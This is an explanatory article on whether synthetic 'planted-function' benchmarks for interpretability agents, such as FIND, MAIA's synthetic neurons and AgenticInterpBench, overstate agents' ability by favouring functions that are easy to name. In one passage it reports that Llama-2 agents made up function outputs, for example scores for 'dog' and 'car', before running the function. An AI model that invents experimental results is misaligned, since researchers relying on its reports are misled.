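# Describability bias in synthetic function benchmarks for interpretability agents

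## What is a planted-function test, and how is it built and scored?

A neural network's behaviour comes from millions or billions of numbers set by training, rather than from instructions that a person wrote. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out what those numbers compute. In much of this work, a researcher picks one part of a network, feeds it inputs, watches the outputs and tries to describe what the part does. This is slow, and since 2023 several groups have used language models to do it. An interpretability agent is a language model that chooses and runs experiments on a system and then describes what the system computes.

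To measure how often an interpretability agent is right, researchers commonly test it on planted functions. Because they build these functions themselves, they know the correct descriptions in advance. Describability bias is a suspected flaw in this method. If the planted functions are easier to put into words than the real parts of a network, the agent will look more able than it is.

### Why real components have no answer key

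A component is a part of the trained network under study, such as a neuron or an attention head. A neuron returns a single number, its activation, for each input. An attention head carries information from one position in a text to another. A circuit is a set of components that together carry out one task.

A description of a component is a phrase or short program that someone else could use to predict the component's outputs. For example, someone given the description "responds to words about road vehicles" would predict a high number for "bus" and a low one for "sadness", so an experiment can prove the description wrong.

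An experiment can show that a description of a component is wrong, but it cannot easily confirm that one is right, because nobody wrote the component and there is no known correct description to compare with. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) says this lack of known-correct explanations slows the whole field. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) adds that it also blocks attempts to validate the procedures used to check explanations, since testing whether a procedure can tell true explanations from false ones requires some that are known to be true.

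One option is to score agents against explanations that human experts have published. Gupta and colleagues consider this expensive and possibly unreliable, and *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) warns that expert explanations can be subjective or incomplete, which makes them a poor standard for scoring. In a planted-function test, the researcher instead writes the description first, builds a function that matches it, and gives the agent the function without the description.

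### One run, on "road transport"

The best-known collection of planted functions is FIND (Function Interpretation and Description). Earlier studies had used at most a few dozen test cases, but Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2023) built more than two thousand for FIND. They also published complete runs, one of which is a good example of what an agent does.

The agent was GPT-4, and the hidden function detected the topic "road transport". The agent could only submit words and read back a number between 0 and 1 for each. Its instructions revealed that a value near 1 meant association with "a particular concept", that there might be more than one such concept, and that the goal was a good simple description of most of the function's behaviour. The agent submitted four batches of words.

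| Batch | Words with a clear response | Words with almost none |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | car 0.9777 | cat 0.0006, dog 0.0013, fish 0.0003, tree 0.0013, house 0.0007 |
| 2 | bicycle 0.4149 | love 0.0005, hate 0.0005, happiness 0.0003, sadness 0.0004, airplane 0.0014 |
| 3 | bus 0.9763, train 0.1294 | running 0.0018, walking 0.0008, boat 0.0004, lion 0.0004, television 0.0002, swimming 0.0002 |
| 4 | motorcycle 0.9519, scooter 0.5351 | helicopter 0.0011, submarine 0.0012 |

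The first batch was a mix of common nouns, and "car" stood out. The second contained emotion words and two more vehicles, and after seeing "bicycle" score well, the agent guessed that the function gave high scores to transport words. To narrow down that guess, the agent used a third batch covering travel by rail, road, water and foot. It then narrowed its hypothesis to ground vehicles and tried to disprove it with a last batch of two more road vehicles and some machines that fly or dive. It finally described the function as selective for ground transportation vehicles.

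Every agent of this type follows the same loop of forming a hypothesis, choosing inputs whose outputs would separate it from its rivals, revising it, and repeating. The run also shows that a planted function can fail to match its label exactly. The function gave a train only 0.13, even though a train is a ground vehicle.

### How FIND makes its functions

FIND contains 1,000 functions on numbers, 1,000 on text strings, and 275 that imitate parts of a language model. Each function is in its own script, which the agent can call but not read.

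Most of the numeric functions are textbook ones with randomly drawn parameters, such as straight lines, sine waves, absolute values and reciprocals. Schwettmann and colleagues then made some of them harder, in ways meant to mimic the mess inside real networks:

- In composition, two simple functions are added or multiplied together. This accounts for 15 per cent of the numeric set.
- Noise adds a random amount to the output, so the agent has to find the curve underneath the scatter.
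- Corruption replaces the function's values on part of its range with random numbers close to the function's average. The agent has to report where the odd stretch begins and ends.
- In approximation, a small neural network trained to imitate the function stands in for it.

The string functions perform operations such as reversing a word ("apple" becomes "elppa") or shifting its last letter along the alphabet ("apple" becomes "appld"). Seventy per cent of them chain operations. For example, replacing "a" with "b" and then capitalising turns "apple" into "BPPLE".

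The 275 synthetic neural modules come closest to what an interpretability agent would meet in practice. None of them is a neuron, or any other isolated part of a network. Each is a prompt to Vicuna-13B, an openly available chat model. For a topic module, the prompt instructs Vicuna to return 1 if the input word is related to a named topic and 0 otherwise. The script then ignores Vicuna's typed answer and reads the probabilities that the model assigned to the two characters. If p₁ is the probability of "1" and p₀ that of "0", the function's output is

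s = p₁ / (p₀ + p₁).

If Vicuna gives "1" a probability of 0.6 and "0" a probability of 0.2 for a word, that word would score 0.75. This is how a detector built on a yes-or-no question could return 0.41 for "bicycle".

There are 140 single-topic modules, with topics taken from the categories of Wikidata, a public database of facts. The topics include lighthouses, Greek mythology, arachnids and the New York Times. Each prompt contains the topic's name word for word, so each function has a short English name before any agent sees it. These functions all come from one template, and a group of functions made from one template is called a function family.

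Schwettmann and colleagues checked that Vicuna carries out the functions as intended. For each topic they collected ten words that people associate with it, and the functions scored those words 0.85 on average, against 0.08 for words from other topics. Some functions fit their labels less well. The "hiking" function scored its own ten words only 0.38 on average, and the "lighthouses" function scored its own 0.49. The function labelled "the relationship of an element to its class" scored its own words 0.89 but unrelated ones 0.71. In cases like these the label only loosely describes what the function does, so an agent that reported the behaviour accurately might not arrive at the label.

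Another 60 modules respond to either of two topics, for example winter sports or time and duration. They imitate real neurons, many of which respond to several unrelated things. The last 75 apply factual relations. Twenty-five are plain, such as mapping a country to its capital or a gemstone to its colour. Each plain relation also has two corrupted versions, which return "undefined" for a small region of the inputs. For example, one version of the capitals function fails for countries in Asia, and another fails for countries in South America. An agent can detect the corruption only if it tests an input from the affected region, such as Japan for the first version or Peru for the second.

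FIND can also vary how much help the agent gets at the start. In the basic setting, the agent has to think of every input itself. In another, researchers give it exemplars, which are inputs chosen in advance so that some make the function respond strongly. For FIND's modules, the agent gets ten exemplars, two related to the function and eight unrelated. This gives it two high-scoring inputs to start from. Without them, it may spend its whole run on words that all score near zero.

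### How FIND marks an answer

For a numeric function the agent writes code that is supposed to reproduce it. If f is the true function and g is the agent's version, the error is

E[(f(x) − g(x))²] / E[f(x)²],

where E stands for the average over inputs from −128 to 128. Dividing by the average size of f² puts functions with large and small outputs on the same scale. An error below 0.1 counts as success.

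An agent can pass this threshold with considerable local error if it gets the function's overall shape right. One published example is a curve that falls gradually from 9.7 to 0.7 around x = 5.7. If an agent found both levels but replaced the gradual fall with a sudden drop at x = 0, the formula would give an error of about 0.03, which passes comfortably.

String code faces a harsher rule, since its output has to match the true output exactly, on a set of ten test strings.

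FIND scores verbal descriptions with a "unit test". A language model acts as the judge and receives the agent's description and three options, one of which shows the function's true behaviour. Given the description "maps countries to capitals", it might have to choose among Germany → Berlin, Germany → Europe and ruby → red. For topic modules, the options are single words. A description of the Greek mythology function should lead the judge to pick "Athena" over "skiing" and "GPU". Each function gets ten such questions, and the unit test score is the share that the judge answers correctly. A worthless description still scores about 0.33 by chance, which is the effective zero of the scale.

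The judge, a copy of Vicuna-13B that Schwettmann and colleagues trained for this one task, seems reliable enough. When given the true descriptions, it chose correctly about 96 per cent of the time for strings and more than 98 per cent for topics and relations. On samples of the modules, its scores had rank correlations of about 0.9 with those of human judges.

The questions are loose because the two wrong options come at random from other functions of the same type, so a description that is too broad will usually still point to the right word. "Transport" would do nearly as well as "road transport" unless a wrong option came from the rail or air transport function, both of which are in the set. Schwettmann and colleagues concede that the test allows vague answers, although they found it more sensitive than asking a model to compare two descriptions directly. For corrupted relations, only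 two of the ten questions come from the corrupted region, so a description that misses the exception entirely can still score 0.8.

### Planted neurons that look at pictures

FIND's functions take words and numbers as input. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to images to test MAIA, an agent that can generate and edit images and measure how strongly a neuron responds to each.

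The synthetic neurons are built from two existing vision systems. Grounded DINO takes a phrase and an image and draws boxes around whatever matches the phrase, and SAM traces the outline of the object inside each box. Given the phrase "stripes", the combined system acts like a neuron that responds to stripes. It returns the image with the striped region highlighted, and an activation equal to Grounded DINO's confidence that stripes are present.

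According to the paper, there are 85 of these neurons, of three kinds. Some respond to one concept, such as "snake" or "pizza". Others respond to either of two concepts, such as trucks or trains. Conditional neurons respond to one concept only when another is present, so a neuron for "dog, given leash" does not respond to a dog without a leash.

The concepts are more realistic than FIND's because they come from a collection of 60,000 descriptions that people wrote for neurons in seven trained vision models, so they resemble things that real neurons respond to. But each concept had to pass two filters. Someone had already put it into words, and Rott Shaham and colleagues kept only concepts that the detector could pick out reliably. They acknowledge that this excludes some things real neurons respond to, such as edges and a radial pattern that flower petals share with bicycle wheels. The detector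 cannot find either when given a phrase, so no synthetic neuron represents them.

Human judges see the true label, say "tail", and descriptions from two sources, then choose the description that fits better. This ranks the sources but does not show whether the better description is correct. A second method, a form of predictive scoring, grades a description by how well it predicts outputs on new inputs. A language model writes prompts for images that should or should not activate the neuron according to the competing descriptions. Another copy of the model selects the prompts that best and worst fit each description. The researchers then generate the images and measure the neuron's activations. This method also works on real neurons because it does not need a true label.

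### Compiled transformers and AgenticInterpBench

In FIND and the synthetic vision neurons, an agent sees only a function's inputs and outputs. Most interpretability researchers examine a network's internals, and testing an agent on that task requires a network whose internals are already known.

A compiled transformer is such a network. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, pass a sequence of tokens (words or characters) through alternating layers of attention heads, which move information between positions, and MLP blocks, which transform the information at each position separately. Training normally sets the weights, but Tracr, a compiler written by Lindner and colleagues, calculates them from a short program in a language called RASP. An instruction that treats each token by itself, such as "is this an x?", becomes an MLP block. An instruction that selects certain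 positions and averages over them becomes an attention head. Tracr places each step in a layer after the steps it depends on and reserves a separate space in the network's working memory for every intermediate result. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) explains that this separation follows from RASP's distinct categories and yes-or-no attention rules. Lindner and colleagues' running example, frac_prevs, gives at each position the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". On the sequence x, a, c, x it returns 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. In the compiled network, one MLP block marks every x, and an attention head in the next layer averages the marks.

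Compiled networks carry out their programs but look very little like trained networks, since most of their weights are zero. Gupta and colleagues therefore used each compiled network as a template and trained a new transformer to match its internal computation as well as its outputs. During training, they ran both networks on one input while overwriting matching parts with the values those parts would have had on a different input, and penalised the new network whenever the two outputs disagreed. They also overwrote parts of the new network that had no match in the template and penalised any effect on the output, to keep the computation out of those parts. The resulting networks have known circuits, and their weights are distributed much like those of an ordinary trained network. The programs do small tasks such as counting, sorting and matching. GPT-4 wrote 26 of the 85 programs, and the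 other 59 came from an earlier collection called TracrBench.

Gupta and colleagues said that their networks were not suitable for judging natural-language descriptions. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) tried to change that by adding written descriptions of the networks' components in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* Their benchmark, AgenticInterpBench, labels 163 components (120 MLP blocks and 43 attention heads) in 84 of the small transformers. The average circuit has about two components and the largest has ten. To label a component, they looked up which variable of the original program it implements and wrote a sentence describing what that variable does. For example, they wrote that the MLP block in frac_prevs signals whether the token at each position is an x.

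Each component also carries one of five tags. An MLP block is tagged as an indicator, which detects a property of a single token and outputs yes or no; a mapper, which transforms the value at each position in some other way; or a combiner, which merges two or more signals. An attention head is tagged as an aggregator, which reduces several positions to a count or a fraction, or a router, which copies content from one position to another.

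The agent receives five input-output examples and a list of the circuit's components. It can read and overwrite any activation. For example, on frac_prevs it could replace the MLP block's output at an "x" with the output from a "c" and check whether the fractions change as if the x were gone. Khan and colleagues have the agent observe, hypothesise and test in a loop. When a test refutes a hypothesis, the agent gets it back as evidence for the next attempt, up to three times per component.

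Scoring has three parts. The tag has to match exactly. Two language models grade the agent's sentence about each component as wrong, partly right or right, and the lower grade counts. The same two models decide whether the agent's account of the circuit's overall task is correct.

The tag score should be compared with a baseline of 64 per cent rather than the 20 per cent expected from random guessing among five tags. Of the 120 MLP blocks, 72 are mappers, and of the 43 attention heads, 32 are aggregators, so an agent that called every MLP block a mapper and every attention head an aggregator would get 104 of the 163 right without running any experiments. An agent may also be able to guess the task description of a simple program from the five examples of inputs and outputs, and its instructions are to trust those examples wherever they conflict with the mechanism it has found. The sentence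 about each component is probably the hardest of the three to get right without looking inside the model.

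## How could choosing describable functions raise an agent's score?

Every planted function began as a phrase or a short program, whereas real components were not chosen for being easy to describe. This difference inflates an agent's score only if agents do better on functions that are easy to describe. With such functions, an agent might think of the right test inputs sooner, reach the right hypothesis sooner, or benefit from scoring that favours a neat phrase.

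### Describability and familiarity

A function is more describable the shorter the phrase or program needed to predict its outputs to a set accuracy. Requiring higher accuracy can make the description longer. For example, "road transport" is enough to predict most of what FIND's road transport function does, but also predicting its weak response to "train" would take a longer description.

Familiarity is the probability a language model assigns to the correct description before it has seen any evidence. It depends on the model and its training data, so a function can be familiar to one agent but not to another.

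A function can be easy to describe but hard to discover. Suppose a function returns 1 for words whose third letter is "k" and 0 for all other words. Six words describe it perfectly, but an agent trying to work out what the function detects would probably try animals, food and emotions long before it thought of third letters.

The opposite case is a complicated mechanism that a model has read about. GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, contains a circuit that completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The published account describes 26 attention heads with several different roles, which is too much to fit in a short phrase, but a model trained on that account might recite it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* reports signs that Claude Opus 4.1, the model behind its agent, had memorised at least one of the published analyses used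 to test it. Khan and colleagues left the "Mary and John" task out of AgenticInterpBench because of this risk.

Short descriptions are usually also more probable, because a language model calculates the probability of a phrase by multiplying the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it. If every word had a probability of 1 in 10, a three-word description would have a probability of 1 in 1,000 and a six-word description 1 in 1,000,000. In real phrases the probability varies widely from word to word, which is why the third-letter rule can be short and still improbable.

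### Where the benchmarks favour both

FIND's topics come from Wikidata categories, so they are subjects that people had already named and catalogued. A language model's training data probably includes thousands of mentions of "Greek mythology" or "winter sports", so this choice favours familiarity as well as describability. Each topic function is a sentence that Vicuna carries out, and different language models are likely to apply a label such as "road transport" to similar things.

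Schwettmann and colleagues used associated words to check how well their functions matched their labels, but they did not filter strictly on the results and kept topics that Vicuna recognised poorly. Besides "hiking" and "lighthouses", the functions for "proteins", "utilization and ownership" and "ratios and proportions" all scored their own words below 0.5 on average. For "utilization and ownership", the average was 0.40, against 0.21 for unrelated words. Rott Shaham and colleagues filtered MAIA's synthetic neurons more strictly, keeping only concepts that their detector could find.

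FIND also hints that a simple description exists by asking the agent for "a good simple description." The agent can then drop complicated hypotheses at little risk. Doing so would be riskier with a real component, which may have no good simple description.

In AgenticInterpBench, the labels come from program variables, such as is_x in frac_prevs. Each of the five tags corresponds to particular RASP instructions, so every component fits the tagging scheme. The agent isn't shown the variable names, but counting and sorting are familiar tasks to any model trained on a lot of code. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits are smaller, more structured and more algorithmic than many mechanisms in naturally trained models.

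### Thinking of the right inputs sooner

An agent testing a topic function learns very little until it tries a word that produces a response. Schwettmann and colleagues observed that agents tend to start with simple words such as "apple", "dog" and "car". This works well when the topic is road transport but badly when it is arachnids or the New York Times.

GPT-4's average unit test score on topic functions was 0.56 when it had to find every input itself and 0.89 when it was given exemplars. Letting it run further experiments as well did not raise the score. Most of its failures therefore came from not finding a word that the function responds to. Once the exemplars gave it two such words, it could usually say what they had in common.

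A name helps with this search because an agent can use it to get from one successful input to others. After "car" succeeds, the agent can think of road vehicles and try "bus" and "motorcycle". Real neurons can also respond to features that don't fit an everyday category, such as the radial pattern shared by flower petals and bicycle wheels. An agent that got a response from a picture of a daisy would probably try roses and leaves next rather than wheels.

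However, a concept that has a name can still be hard to find. Agents missed arachnids, for example, because they rarely began with spiders. Researchers can also reduce the advantage of describable functions by supplying inputs. MAIA has a tool that searches a large image collection for the 15 images that activate a neuron most, so it does not have to think of them. Rott Shaham and colleagues found that MAIA's descriptions predicted neurons less well without this tool, and also when it had the tool but could not generate new images. Starting inputs help, but the agent still has to choose some tests itself.

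### Holding the right hypothesis sooner

Even with equally informative inputs, an agent needs less evidence to accept a description it already considered likely. Bayes' rule makes this exact by multiplying the prior odds of a hypothesis by how much better it predicted the new evidence than its rivals did.

Imagine an agent whose queries all have yes-or-no answers. The correct description predicts every answer, while its rivals taken together give each answer only a 50 per cent chance. Each query then doubles the odds on the correct description, which amounts to one bit of information. If the description starts with probability p, its odds after n queries are

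p / (1 − p) × 2ⁿ.

The odds on a description with prior probability p become even after about log₂(1/p) queries. That is about 10 queries when p is 1 in 1,000 and about 20 when p is 1 in 1,000,000.

Ten extra queries matter only because the agent's budget is fixed. After 15 queries, the agent would be about 97 per cent sure of the first description but only 3 per cent sure of the second, even if both were equally correct and the experiments equally well chosen.

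Actual queries often yield much less than a bit. If the agent thinks a word has a 1 in 100 chance of getting a response, testing that word yields about 0.08 bits on average. At that rate, ten bits would take more than 120 queries, so the agent needs far more queries to identify a description it initially considers improbable. Functions that return graded numbers can give more information per query once the agent has found the region where the numbers vary.

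There is good evidence that names help people form hypotheses. Zettersten and Lupyan, in *Finding categories through words* (2020), asked 50 adults to sort circles into two boxes, with feedback after each attempt. Each circle had three colours, one of which always indicated the correct box. Half the participants saw colours that are easy to name, such as blue and orange. The others saw colours that English speakers name inconsistently, including a dusty pink that only 7 per cent of people called "grey", its most common name. The rule had the same structure for both groups, but participants with easily named colours sorted 84.0 per cent of circles correctly, against 67.7 per cent for the others.

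This experiment isolates the effect of names on hypotheses rather well. The researchers chose all the inputs and scored only the sorting, so the gap can't be explained by a better search or a generous judge. Differences between the colours might have contributed. In the first experiment, the two colours that revealed the answer were less alike in the easily named set. When Zettersten and Lupyan used an easily named pair that was more alike than the hard-to-name pair, the gap shrank but remained, at 82.7 against 75.0 per cent. A later experiment with more closely matched colours found the effect again.

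*Comparing methods of category learning* similarly reports that people learned the same category structures better from a classic set of stimuli than from rocket ships, and that they described the classic stimuli with more compact verbal rules.

The learner also has to know the word. *Nameability Supports Rule-Based Category Learning* (2023) compared 90 adults with 97 children aged four to six, using colours such as "red" and "mauve". Easily named colours improved adults' learning by about 1.06 standard deviations and children's by 0.57. Children who knew more of the rare colour words were better at learning categories that used hard-to-name colours. "Mauve" is a single word for everyone but only helps a child who knows it, which resembles the difference between describability and familiarity. Children with large vocabularies may also learn faster for other reasons, so the comparison is not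 conclusive.

These studies tested people, and the effect could be larger or smaller in a language model. A model writes its hypotheses in words, which might make it depend more on names. But it also has a far larger vocabulary than any participant, so it would have names for more things.

In some cases an agent may need no experiments. Khan and colleagues gave 31 of their tasks to Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent. In four, it inferred the task from the five input-output examples without loading the network. Across all 31, its task descriptions were about 77 per cent accurate, the same as those of the agent that Khan and colleagues had designed to test each component.

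### Scoring that rewards a phrase

An agent's score depends on what it knows about a function and how much the test requires it to know. In FIND's string tasks, the GPT-4 agent wrote both code and a verbal description. Its code succeeded on 23 per cent of the functions, while its descriptions scored 0.82 on the unit test. The two scores aren't directly comparable, because guessing earns about 0.33 on the unit test and almost nothing on the code test, and because writing correct code is a separate skill. But Schwettmann and colleagues attribute the gap to the unit test being more forgiving of vague or slightly wrong descriptions.

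The corrupted relations show this tolerance more clearly. Agents almost never found the region where a relation fails, and they described the corrupted and plain functions in very similar ways. Yet the agents scored slightly higher on the corrupted functions.

Lenient marking can raise any score, but it helps most when one broad phrase covers most of a function's behaviour. For example, "maps countries to capitals" covers most of what even a corrupted capitals function does. If a function instead responds to "bus", "Tuesday", "copper" and dozens of other words with nothing obvious in common, an agent might discover several of them, but no short phrase would cover the words it had not tried. The agent would score low even if it had learned as much from its experiments as one that had found the capitals rule.

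The human judges of MAIA's synthetic neurons compare descriptions with a reference phrase. This method creates a similar problem, because it works only when a phrase can accurately describe the function.

A phrase can also match the reference labels without conveying anything about the neuron. *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (2024) scored explanations of real neurons by their textual similarity to human-written labels. Labeling every neuron "depictions" scored better than any genuine explanation method. The paper suggests that annotators disagreed so much that generic descriptions came closest to their labels overall. MAIA's synthetic neurons take their concepts from the same collection of labels. They avoid the disagreement because the chosen phrase defines what the neuron does, but the result still shows that similarity to a phrase can be a poor measure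 of knowledge about a neuron.

Predictive scoring should be less vulnerable because it tests a description against the function's outputs. In MAIA's version, though, the test images come from the competing descriptions. If all the descriptions miss what a neuron responds to, the images may miss it too. Rott Shaham and colleagues note that the method mainly distinguishes between labelling procedures, and that it is informative only if their descriptions lead to relevant images.

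### How the mix of functions changes the average

A benchmark score is an average over different classes of function:

average success = Σ (share of the class) × (success in the class).

The sum runs over all the classes. Describability bias arises when the classes' shares of the benchmark differ from their shares of real components and the agent's success varies between classes. An agent that did equally well on every class would get the same average from any mix.

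The following numbers are invented to show the effect. "Unnamed" functions are those for which no short phrase works.

| | Easily named | Hard to name | Unnamed | Average on benchmark | Average on real components |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of benchmark | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | | |
| Share of real components | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | | |
| Agent A's success | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| Agent B's success | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.76 | 0.62 |

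For agent A, the benchmark average is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.84. On the real mix, it is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.53. The benchmark overstates A's ability by 0.31 and B's by 0.14, so subtracting a fixed amount from every score would not correct it. It also ranks A above B, so a researcher who chose by benchmark score would pick the worse agent for real components.

A leads by 0.1 on easily named functions, B leads by 0.3 on unnamed ones, and they tie on the rest. The order therefore reverses, with B ahead, only if unnamed functions are more than a third as common as easily named ones.

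If the real share of each class of functions were known, a researcher could partly correct the bias by averaging the success rates measured in each class, weighted by those shares. This works for easily named and hard-to-name functions, as long as agents do as well on real functions in a class as on planted ones. It cannot work for unnamed functions, because the benchmark contains none and so provides no success rate for them.

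That missing rate could be anything from 0 to 1, so with the real shares above, A's average could be anywhere from 0.45 to 0.85, and B's from 0.42 to 0.82. The benchmark results would give almost no evidence about which agent is better, no matter how many easily named functions the researcher added.

### Easy to state but hard to discover

One objection is that a short description does not make a function easy to recover. FIND's numeric functions have short formulas, but GPT-4 recovered only a third of them. One that it missed is the curve that falls from 9.7 to 0.7 around x = 5.7. The agent tested every whole number from −50 to 50 and got 8.05 at x = 5 and 1.23 at x = 7, but it reported that the function fell between x = −6 and x = 0.

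The objection is correct that describability and difficulty are different. A benchmark of describable functions can be very hard, so a low score on it is not evidence against the bias. The relevant comparison is with the same agent's performance on real components. Planted functions may be easier to name but harder to search, particularly if researchers supply strongly activating inputs for real components but not for planted ones. These two differences could cancel out, or the benchmark could understate the agent's ability. There are reasons to expect an inflated score, but only measurements can establish the direction and size of the error.

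### Are functions without words part of the task?

Another objection is that explanations are for people, so an agent is hardly at fault for failing to explain behaviour that nobody could put into a usable form. Schwettmann and colleagues describe the larger task as labelling "human-interpretable sub-computations", and they present FIND as a test of abilities that are necessary but not sufficient for that task. On this view, the average should exclude unnamed functions. In the invented example, excluding them gives A 0.75 and B 0.70 on real components, so the benchmark ranked the agents correctly.

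This is a reasonable limit on the task, but A's 0.84 would then describe its success only on components that have short descriptions, and nobody knows in advance which components those are. If a component has no short description, the agent will probably return a phrase anyway, since it was told to, and the reader would have no easy way to tell this phrase from a good description. It would be more useful for the agent to report that no short description fits, but a benchmark in which every function has a short description cannot test whether the agent would do this. People can also use explanations longer than a phrase, such as a program or a list of cases.

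Which functions fall within the task also depends on the language used to describe them, because how simple a concept is depends on the words a speaker starts with. The philosopher Nelson Goodman illustrated this with an invented word, "grue". A thing is grue if someone examines it before a certain date and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. This sounds contrived to an English speaker, who needs two colours and a date to define it. But someone who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen", which swaps the two colours, would need both of those words and a date to define "green".

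Zettersten and Lupyan give a more familiar example. A set of T-like and L-like shapes varies in two dimensions when measured by the positions of their lines, but to someone who knows the alphabet it varies in only one, from T to L. Researchers extend their vocabulary in the same way when they coin terms such as "previous-token head" for an attention head that attends to the token before the current one. A component that takes a paragraph to describe today might have a two-word name in a few years, and one that is awkward to describe in English might already take only a line of code.

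## Do agents do better on functions that are familiar or easy to name?

Agents probably do better on functions that are familiar or easy to name, but the advantage varies widely between models and tasks, and most of the evidence concerns equations and computer programs rather than parts of a neural network. The most direct test gave 18 models the same hidden functions with and without a meaningful name, and every model did better with the name. FIND is closer to interpretability work, but its scores are poor evidence about familiarity because its groups of functions differ in too many other ways.

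### FIND's results from 2023

Schwettmann and colleagues tested four models as agents, all long since superseded, and the table shows three of them. The code rows give the share of functions that the agent's code reproduced. The other rows give unit test scores, where guessing earns about 0.33. "Exemplars only" means the model wrote its description from ten supplied inputs without running its own experiments.

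| Task | Llama-2-70b | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numeric functions, code | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.33 |
| Strings, code | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| Strings, description | 0.33 | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| Topics, own experiments only | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| Topics, exemplars only | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Topics, exemplars and experiments | 0.62 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Relations, own experiments only | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.78 |
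| Relations, exemplars only | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Relations, exemplars and experiments | 0.46 | 0.68 | 0.92 |

Without exemplars, GPT-4 described topic functions worse than relations or string operations, even though each topic function began as a name of a few words. If ease of naming decided these scores, topics should have scored highest. The raw scores understate the differences because the judge can guess correctly by chance. If a description either settles a question or leaves the judge guessing among three options, GPT-4's 0.56 on topics means that its descriptions settled about a third of the questions, compared with two-thirds for relations and nearly three-quarters for strings.

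The order makes more sense as a ranking of how much a badly chosen input reveals. Any word reveals something about a string function. For example, "apple" might come back as "elppa" or "BPPLE". A topic function returns almost zero for nearly every word. A relation returns "undefined" for the wrong kind of input, but the instructions suggested that agents try "places, events, and people". Nineteen of the 25 plain relations take a place or a person as input, so an agent following this advice would soon get an answer other than "undefined".

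Schwettmann and colleagues also blame the agents' search, which tended to start from common words. The searches were short, averaging 4.1 exchanges with the function per run for GPT-4 and 2.1 for GPT-3.5.

Familiarity could still be part of the explanation. Before any evidence, "animals" is a more probable guess than "arachnids", so an agent that tests its most probable guesses first will reach arachnids late. But few words trigger the arachnid function, so even an agent with no preference among topics would take a while to find one. The published scores do not separate these two causes.

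Exemplars also narrowed the gap between the agents on topics. GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 by 0.17 when both had to find their own inputs, but by only 0.01 when both had exemplars and could experiment. On relations, GPT-4 did slightly worse with exemplars alone than with its own experiments alone, and best with both. Two working examples can leave a relation ambiguous, which a few more experiments can resolve.

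Llama-2 scored low because it often made up a function's outputs instead of running the function, a failure unrelated to whether the function's subject is familiar. In one run on the "journalism" function, the smaller Llama-2 model reported 0.8 for "dog" and 0.6 for "car" before it had received any output.

The slightly higher scores on corrupted relations are also puzzling, since agents usually did worse on more complicated functions. Schwettmann and colleagues attribute the higher scores to the lenient unit test. Leniency explains why agents were penalized so little for missing the corruption, but does not by itself explain why they scored higher.

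Some of the leniency probably arises because the wrong options are chosen at random. For example, an agent might describe the capitals function that fails for South America simply as mapping countries to capitals. The judge might then have to choose among "Peru → undefined", "ruby → red" and "Nile → Africa". The description is wrong about Peru, but the judge would probably still pick that option because Peru is the only country listed. The remaining difference may be chance, since FIND has only 25 plain relations and 50 corrupted ones.

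Across FIND, function type, complexity, the difficulty of finding an informative input and the scoring rule all vary together. GPT-4's results of 0.33 on numeric functions and 0.82 on string descriptions therefore cannot show whether it does better on more familiar functions. A fair comparison has to vary familiarity and hold the other factors constant.

### Known equations in unfamiliar forms

Physics is convenient for this because a well-known equation can be rearranged into a form that textbooks rarely print. In *LLM-SRBench*, Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) rearranged 100 equations from Richard Feynman's physics lectures by solving each one for one of its inputs. For example, the formula for kinetic energy, E = ½mv², could become v = √(2E/m). The physics and the variables stay the same, but a model has probably seen the first form far more often. *LLM-SRBench* built on earlier reports,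 including Wu and colleagues' *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), that language models often struggle with unfamiliar versions of familiar problems.

The model must find the equation from a table of data, a description of the problem and the meaning of each variable. Shojaee and colleagues kept the 111 rearranged equations within the originals' range of complexity, measured by the number of elements in each formula. They then compared the two sets at equal complexity, averaging over several search methods and three language models (Llama-3.1-8B, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o-mini). The rearranged equations were considerably harder to recover, even among the simplest formulas.

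On the original equations, Llama-3.1-8B's error dropped sharply within the first few attempts, which looks more like recalling an answer than gradually working one out.

However, the gap overstates the effect of rearrangement alone, because Shojaee and colleagues removed every rearranged equation that a language model could write down without seeing the data, and they describe no such filter for the originals. The filter makes sense for a benchmark meant to resist recall, but it removed the rearranged equations that models found easiest to guess, which explains an unknown part of the gap. Rearranging can also introduce square roots and divisions, which may be harder to infer from data even when the formula doesn't get longer.

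GPT-4o-mini still got 7.2 per cent of the remaining equations right without any data, so the filter had not made them wholly unfamiliar. *A-SR* (2026), which uses the benchmark to test a newer search method, points out that a transformed equation can keep recognisable algebraic patterns and that the problem description still gives useful hints.

The other 128 problems in LLM-SRBench should be even less familiar, because each combines known terms with invented ones. For the speed of a chemical reaction, for example, −kA² is a known term and kA²/(1 + βA⁴) is an invented one, where A is a concentration. GPT-4o proposed the terms and checked that they were new in context, and two experts judged whether the results were plausible.

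Comparing these problems with the rearranged equations gives no consistent answer. The table shows results for two search methods, LLM-SR and LaSR, both using GPT-4o-mini to propose equations. The figures for invented terms are averages across the four scientific fields, weighted by the number of problems in each. A prediction counts as accurate only if it is within 10 per cent of the true value at every test point.

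| | Equation recovered: rearranged | Equation recovered: invented terms | Accurate predictions: rearranged | Accurate predictions: invented terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-SR | 32% | 14% | 40% | 50% |
| LaSR | 6% | 11% | 50% | 40% |

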